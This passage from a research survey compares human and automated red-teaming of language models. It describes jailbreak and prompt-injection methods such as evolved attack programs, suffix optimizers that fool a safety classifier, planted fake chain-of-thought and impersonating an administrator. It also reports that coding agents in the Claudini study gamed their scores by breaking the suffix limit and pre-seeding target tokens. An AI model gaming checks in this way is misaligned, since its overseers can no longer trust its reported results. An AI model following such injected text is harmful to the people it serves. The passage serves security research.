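Nasr and colleagues compared the program with human contestants on 29 scenarios that both had attempted, each a combination of a task, a defense and a model. The program succeeded on 20 (69%), and the contestants as a group succeeded on all 29. Three contestants attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The best contestant's lead of about two scenarios is too small to show that a good human attacker beats the program.

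The 100% figure also needs some care because the detailed results list three human success rates of 0.0% on defended models. Nasr and colleagues write that contestants defeated every challenge, which could still be true if the successes were so rare that the rates rounded to zero.

Results on prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks. In many prompt injection scenarios, the attacker wants the agent to do something ordinary, such as send an email, that its real user didn't ask for. The request itself isn't harmful, and the best tactics disguise it as a normal part of the task. People may be better or worse at disguising instructions this way than at getting past a refusal.

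### The advantage of a crowd

The gap between 69% and 100% compares one run of a program with hundreds of people, and any large group has an advantage even if its members aren't very good. Suppose that 500 people attack the same scenario independently and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The same formula applies to a program's repeated tries. The next table shows how the result changes with group size and each person's chance.

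| Attackers | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |

If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking any given scenario, the probability that at least one of them would break it is 0.9934, and the probability that the group would break all 29 scenarios is 0.9934^29, or about 83%. Each person alone would break fewer than one of the 29 on average. Nasr and colleagues note that fewer than 500 people usually attempted each scenario, so the effect in their competition was smaller, but many contestants probably also had much more than a 1% chance of success.

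On one challenge with Prompt Sandwiching, only about one in 500 submissions (0.2%) against one version of GPT-5 Mini succeeded. A single person would probably have given up long before making 500 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attackers are independent, but real people aren't. Suppose everyone in the crowd knows the same few tactics, which work on 1% of scenarios and never on the rest. Each person would succeed 1% of the time on average, but 500 of them together would still break only 1% of the scenarios. A crowd therefore gains most when its members try different things. This is also why six programs together could break twice as many requests on DeRTa as the best one alone, and why running the same program again may help less than adding another person.

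It is unclear how much repeated runs would help. If the program had a 69% chance of success on every scenario, two runs would raise its expected success rate to 90% and four would raise it to 99%. But if it failed mainly on nine scenarios that it could hardly ever break, more runs would change little. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to help significantly, because results varied a good deal from run to run. Since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, several short runs might also be a better use of 800 queries than one long run.

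They found that people were more efficient per query, with the best participant needing as few as 50. But their measure apparently gives every contestant a separate query budget. At 50 queries each, 500 contestants would use 25,000 in total, about 30 times the program's budget.

In Li and colleagues' study, at most three people attempted each request, against an ensemble of six programs, some of which tried thousands of candidates. The testers' lead on RR and LAT is therefore better evidence of human ability than the 100% in the competition, which depended more on a crowd. However, Li and colleagues' testers also had the advantage of conversation.

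### What prizes and information change

Prizes bring in more people and keep them trying. Gray Swan (2025) reported on a month-long competition, held with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviors. They succeeded 62,000 times (3.4%) and shared $171,800. The prize money came to less than $3 per success, but that figure excludes the participants' time, most of which was unpaid. Li and colleagues describe human testing as orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks.

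Prize rules also influence which attacks people look for. Nasr and colleagues awarded $200 for the shortest successful text on each challenge and deducted points for every token, to encourage contestants to keep improving their attacks. A contestant with one working attack could therefore earn more by shortening it than by looking for a different kind. Such a contest's winning entries might understate how many tactics would have worked.

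The results also depend on who takes part. On several challenges, people succeeded more often against the defended model than against the same model undefended. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% with no defense. The defense is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so perhaps different people attempted the two versions, or people practiced on one before trying the other.

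The contestants also didn't know that there might be a defense. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about the defenses in place, and their results on MELON support this. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The guided search succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B when it had no description of MELON. With a full description, it quickly found a tactic that exploited the difference between the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

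The search method was the same in both cases, and the extra information led it to a tactic suited to the defense. This is fairly good evidence that some failures of automated search come from a lack of information about what to look for. The guided search could evidently move between tactics, since it tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and several kinds of disguise without specific instructions, although Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them.

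Both of the studies that tested jailbreaks included Circuit Breakers, a defense from a 2024 paper. Scale AI's human testers succeeded on 51.7% of HarmBench requests against RR, a version from the same paper, compared with 5.4% for PAIR and 2.9% for GCG. A year later, an attacker model trained by Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, using single prompts.

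The tests differed in several ways that favored the trained attacker. It made 160 tries per request, in 32 sessions of five, while its weights adapted to what worked. It could read the methods section of the defense's paper, and its score reflected the target's token probabilities, which Scale AI's testers couldn't see. The result suggests that prompts capable of breaking this defense in one message existed for nearly every request and that PAIR and GCG had failed to find them, but it doesn't show that the program was a better attacker than the testers.

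## 2025 to 2026: searching over attack programs and training attacker models

When PAIR or GCG fails to find a jailbreak prompt that exists, a researcher can change the attack's code and try again. Until 2025, people did most of this work by hand, reading the failures, editing the code and publishing the result as a new attack. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct software, can now do much of it. They search over attack programs, changing a program's code at each step.

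The attack program still runs its own search, which may swap tokens, as GCG does, or have a model rewrite whole prompts. The agent runs the program on some test requests, reads the results and writes a new version. Doumbouya and colleagues had already searched over programs with h4rm3l, but those programs were chains of text operations. The newer ones can also query the target, store its replies and decide what to do next.

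*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoSynth, whose agents write code that turns a request into a conversation. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rewrote token-level optimizers. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 47 published jailbreaks to revise, combine and add to.

| System | What the agents rewrite | What one attack looks like | Access to the target |
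|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Code that builds an opening prompt | A conversation | Black-box |
| Claudini | The optimizer that chooses tokens | A suffix of 15 to 30 tokens | White-box |
| RedDarwin | Complete attack procedures | Whatever the procedure calls for, including conversations | Black-box |

### EvoSynth: code in place of prompts

EvoSynth uses four agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. One probes the target and chooses a general approach, such as role-play, and a specific idea within it. Another writes a program that turns a harmful request into an opening prompt, and keeps rewriting the code until the results are good enough. A third picks a program from the growing collection and holds the conversation with the target. After a failure, the fourth, a coordinator, decides whether the idea or the code was at fault and has the responsible agent try again.

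The exploitation agent doesn't always pick the program with the best record. The probability of picking a program is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is its estimated value and β is normally 0.5. After each session with reward R, the estimate becomes

new Q = 0.9 × Q + 0.1 × R

Suppose R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and two programs have values of 0.8 and 0.3. The agent picks the higher-valued one 73% of the time. If that program then fails, its value drops to 0.72, and the agent picks it 70% of the time in the next session.

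Chen and colleagues tested EvoSynth on HarmBench requests, allowing it at most 180 queries per request and the other attacks at least as many. X-Teaming, which plans conversations in ordinary language, came closest to EvoSynth.

| Target model | PAIR | X-Teaming | EvoSynth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 52.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 58.0% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
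| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Average of seven models | 65.0% | 85.7% | 95.9% |

Nearly 90% of EvoSynth's lead over X-Teaming comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Llama models. On the other four models, X-Teaming left little room for improvement.

Chen and colleagues also replaced each agent in turn with something simpler. Replacing the agent that writes code lowered the average to 68.1%, about the same as PAIR's, while replacing the agent that chooses the approach lowered it only to 91.1%. This is good evidence that writing programs helped, and it suggests that carrying out an idea well mattered more than the choice of idea.

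The evidence that EvoSynth's attacks are new is much weaker. Chen and colleagues compared the embeddings of its prompts, found a median distance of 0.82, against 0.63 for X-Teaming, and concluded that the agents keep inventing new mechanisms. But embedding distance doesn't measure how many different tactics there are. It is an especially poor guide here because at least one kind of EvoSynth program disguises its text at random on every run, so two prompts from the same program can look unrelated.

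They also argue that complex programs work better against the strongest models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of calls a program made to other language models had a correlation of 0.20 with success, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation.

### Claudini: agents that improve token search

The agents in *Claudini* write optimizers that search for jailbreak suffixes, instead of writing the suffixes directly. Within a fixed amount of computation, each optimizer must lower the same kind of loss that GCG uses. An agent starts with more than 30 published optimizers and their results. It then proposes a new one, writes the code, runs it on a few targets and reads the score, usually repeating this about a hundred times. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent.

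The researchers first attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe so that developers can filter what reaches another model. The goal was to find a 30-token suffix that made the model classify a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its optimizers on one message, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

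| Optimizer | Loss on the development message | Loss on the 40 test messages | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO (published) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC (published) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG (published) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's best, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's best, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

A loss of 0.91 means the model gives the desired output a probability of about 0.40, and a loss of 0.23 means about 0.79. The published optimizers did better than the agent's on the development message but much worse on the test messages. The 80% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the version with the highest success rate on the test messages from a run of 100, while I-GCG was the best of only 33. Still, the gap is 13 messages out of 40, and a second run that started independently came close to the same result.

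The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. A 20-token suffix in untrusted text had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's harmless instruction. The best agent-written optimizers succeeded on all 50 instructions. The best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after the researchers automatically tuned its settings with Optuna.

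The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. They had developed these optimizers by making three smaller models output sequences of ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning for an optimizer to exploit, so only better optimization lowers the loss. The researchers then ran the finished optimizer from scratch on the 70-billion-parameter model, with full access to its weights. The search method carried over to an unrelated model, but this is an easier test than transferring a fixed suffix.

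### Where the improvement came from

According to *Claudini*, most of the progress came from merging parts of published optimizers and tuning their settings. The agents produced few new ideas, and most of those were ways to restart a stalled search, for instance by replacing some tokens at random. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same basic method.

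The researchers tested how much the agents relied on earlier work by giving them only GCG instead of the whole library. The table shows each agent's lowest loss on the random-token task.

| Agent | Whole library | GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The best published method reached 1.70 after automatic tuning. Claude did worse than that without the library and much better with it. Even the "GCG only" figures partly reflect other people's work, because the agents had internet access and Claude found and used another published attack.

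The agents also cheated, or came close to it. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and starting each search from the last good result. The development loss fell sharply, but the attacks got no better on the test messages. GPT-5.5 found that a 15-token suffix has room for the ten tokens the target is supposed to produce, and started the search with those tokens already in it. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. An agent that can rewrite the attack can also find ways to improve the score without improving the attack, so results on fresh targets matter more here than in a test of a fixed program.

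### Weak optimizers and small neighborhoods

The safeguard test comes close to separating an attack's reach from the quality of its search. Every optimizer had the same 30 tokens and the same amount of computation, so all of them could in principle produce the same suffixes. The best agent-written optimizer succeeded on 32 of the 40 messages and I-GCG on 19, so for at least 13 messages a working suffix existed and I-GCG missed it. On those messages, 30 tokens were enough and I-GCG needed a better search method, as Zou and colleagues' results on Llama 2 had suggested for GCG.

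GCG may still have been limited partly by how little it can change a suffix in one step, since it replaces one token at a time. The best optimizer from the random-token task descends from a method that treats the suffix as a blend of possible tokens, can adjust every position at once, and only later settles on real tokens. Random replacements when a search stalls also allow larger jumps. Better optimizers therefore differ from GCG partly in how much they can change in one step, even though their final suffixes are no longer than GCG's.

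None of this makes token search better at changing tactics. Both tests also suited it unusually well, because the target only had to produce a short, fixed output, either a verdict or a single word. A jailbreak has to elicit a long, useful answer, and a suffix that forces the first few words may not be enough.

The result weakens some earlier comparisons, because many papers report that an attacker model beat GCG, usually with GCG on its standard settings. *Claudini* recommends that researchers compare new attacks with optimizers that an agent has tuned, and that developers test defenses against such agents before claiming the defenses are robust.

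These optimizers need the target's gradients, so an attacker can't run them directly on a closed model. However, the UK's AI Security Institute has reported that its automated attack, boundary point jailbreaking, can get past the filters that protect some leading commercial models.

### RedDarwin: breeding whole attacks

RedDarwin, published in October 2026, applies the same kind of outer search to complete jailbreak procedures. Ma and colleagues rewrote 47 published attacks, among them TAP, Crescendo and the past-tense attack, as programs that a coding agent can run and edit. The agent, Kimi K3, has three ways to produce a new one:

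- It revises one attack, keeping the central idea and changing the parts that seem to fail.
- It combines two attacks by building parts of one into the workings of the other.
- It proposes an attack with no assigned parent, after seeing the existing collection and the record of past failures.

The agent tests each candidate on four target models with 50 AdvBench requests, reads the full transcripts and corrects the code. A candidate joins the collection only if it beats the attacks it came from, and new candidates can then be built from it.

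An attack that does badly may still contain a part that makes others better. RedDarwin therefore chooses parents for combination by how well their descendants have done, whatever their own success rates. Each parent gets a random priority

priority ~ Beta(1 + ΣR, 1 + Σ(1 − R))

where the sums run over its descendants and R is a descendant's success rate. A parent whose three descendants succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time has an average priority of 0.68. One whose descendants managed 30%, 20% and 10% has an average of 0.32, and a parent that the program has never tried starts at 0.5.

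The agent improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their mean success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. It had revised the attacks using the same requests and models, so these figures partly measure how well it had adapted to them. Ma and colleagues then froze the collection and tested the five published attacks and eleven of the agent's that had done best during development. They used 50 StrongREJECT requests, the same four models and three new ones. The table averages the attacks' results.

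| Attacks | Development requests and models | New requests, same models | New requests, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best published attacks | 50% | 39% | 37% |
| Eleven best agent-written attacks | 92% | 85% | 65% |

The agent's attacks remained useful on new models, but their lead over published attacks varied. On MiniMax M3, the agent's attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the published attacks. The averages were 61% and 27% on GLM-5.3 Flash, and 45% and 46% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of the agent's attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time during development but only 12% of the time on Gemini.

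The attacks without assigned parents lost the most. The three best of them averaged 97% in development and 55% on the three new models, while the three best combinations fell from 98% to 72%. Six attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with *Claudini*'s finding that recombining published work has so far been more effective than starting from scratch.

### How much the collection helps an agent

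Ma and colleagues also let coding agents choose attacks from the collection, edit them, write more code and adapt to the target's replies, with at most ten queries per request. Kimi K3 succeeded on 100% of the requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, outperforming TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo on all three targets.

The ten queries don't include the development work. Testing 72 candidates once on 50 requests and four models takes 14,400 attack runs, and the agent tested many candidates more than once. The result on GPT-5.6 Sol is also less surprising than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Luna, a model in the same family, was one of the four development targets. Ma and colleagues say the two models may share weaknesses.

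To see what the collection contributed, they took it away from two agents and tested them on 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Agent | Attacks available | After 1 query | After 5 queries | After 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | Published attacks | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | Published and new attacks | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | None | 10% | 30% | 30% |
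| Grok 4.6 | Published and new attacks | 5% | 45% | 50% |

With the full collection of attacks, Kimi K3 tripled its success rate using the same number of queries, which suggests that a capable model fails to come up with many attacks it could carry out. The published attacks alone doubled the rate, and the new ones added only five successful requests, which could be chance. Grok 4.6 succeeded on four more requests with the full collection, so the benefit depends on how well an agent can choose among the attacks and adapt them.

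DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the development targets, judged all the replies. Ma and colleagues had people check a sample of its judgments, and the checkers mostly agreed with them. But over many rounds the agent kept whatever the judge scored highly, so any type of reply that the judge overrated would have been more likely to survive. Testing on new requests doesn't remove this bias, because the same judge scored those replies.

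### GPT-Red: training the attacker itself

OpenAI trained the attacker model's weights instead of searching over attack programs. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that OpenAI used to test its browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) presents a much larger version. It is mainly a prompt injection attacker, although its training also included jailbreaks, and OpenAI keeps it in-house.

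GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train against each other. A round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as answering email or editing code, and a defender model to do it. It also picks one place where outside text enters the task and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack for that place, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises it.
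3. It submits a final version. A check rejects the attack if it changes anything a real attacker couldn't control.
4. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the defenders learn to resist an attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with only one defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow set of attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' attacker had settled on one word. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained later versions against many defenders with different strengths. When they replayed attacks that an early version had found against one of nine defenders, the attacks often failed against the others, so the attacker had adapted to each opponent. They judged how varied GPT-Red's attacks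 were mostly by reading them.

They also found that, with the same number of queries, an untrained attacker model that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. The gap widened with more queries. PAIR's attacker model, which was much weaker, had got stuck repeating itself when it revised its attacks.

### The comparison with people

In its announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a late 2025 public prompt injection competition, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own replica of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

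Like Nasr and colleagues' competition, this test involved prompt injection, so its result may not carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI also built the attacker, the target and the replica, and outside groups can't repeat the test because they don't have GPT-Red.

Two other things make the gap hard to interpret. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, and considerably better when it could query the target. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore probably comes from its tools and the rest from its training. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, probably including GPT-5.1 or close relatives of it, though not on these scenarios.

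OpenAI's announcement and paper also describe the human results differently. The announcement gives the share of scenarios, while the paper describes average attack success rates. If the 13% is an average over individual attempts, it doesn't conflict with Nasr and colleagues' competition, in which the contestants together broke every scenario and the program broke 69% of them.

A footnote in the paper says the result "does not imply that GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers", who may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

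### A new class of attack

During its training, an early version of GPT-Red found a kind of prompt injection that its developers hadn't seen before. The attack plants text that resembles a reasoning model's own chain of thought, so the target treats a planted claim as a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

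This is better evidence of invention than AutoDAN-Turbo's library or EvoSynth's embedding distances, because the researchers recognized a specific mechanism and didn't know of an earlier example. However, people could find it too. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) first reported the attack as new, then added that an unconnected team had come up with a very similar one around the same time for a winning hackathon entry. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found the attack before the other team first wrote about theirs, and has updated its paper to acknowledge their work.

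GPT-Red also relied on tactics that people used long before programs attacked language models, such as claiming false authority. It could practice on a simulation before attacking an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by posing as a trusted administrator, and it also achieved its two other goals.

### Using the attacks as training data

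OpenAI used GPT-Red mainly to produce training examples for GPT-5.6. The figures it published for how well this worked differ widely because they measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios and could query it, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. MIT Technology Review reports a success rate of just under 23% for some of the strongest attacks, compared with more than 90% on GPT-5.

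The highest figure is the most informative about new threats because it comes from a test in which OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The 0.05% mostly shows that the model had learned to resist an attacker it had trained with. None of the human-written attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6. One appeared to, but a human reviewer found a grading error.

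For a developer, these results make the variety of an attacker's attacks more important than its success rate, since the defender learns only from the attacks it encounters in training. OpenAI doesn't plan to release GPT-Red, and training it used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's main products. An attacker outside OpenAI can build something like RedDarwin fairly cheaply, using a coding agent and the published literature.

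### Human testers in late 2026

GPT-Red still has weaknesses that a human tester wouldn't have. MIT Technology Review reports that it is poor at attacks that need a conversation, even though it trained on some. It is also not yet very good at using images, according to the same report. In 2024, Scale AI's human testers also had their largest advantage over programs in conversational attacks.

OpenAI still employs human testers and says that they find attacks GPT-Red misses. It sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person came up with and asks for every variation. GPTFuzzer did much the same with templates from the internet, but with a far weaker model. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that human expertise will remain very important and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

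Gray Swan, the company behind several of the large public competitions, remarked in October 2026 that the pool of capable human testers is shrinking. If so, average results from open competitions will increasingly reflect people who have little chance against the strongest models, and will be a weaker measure of what the few remaining experts can do.
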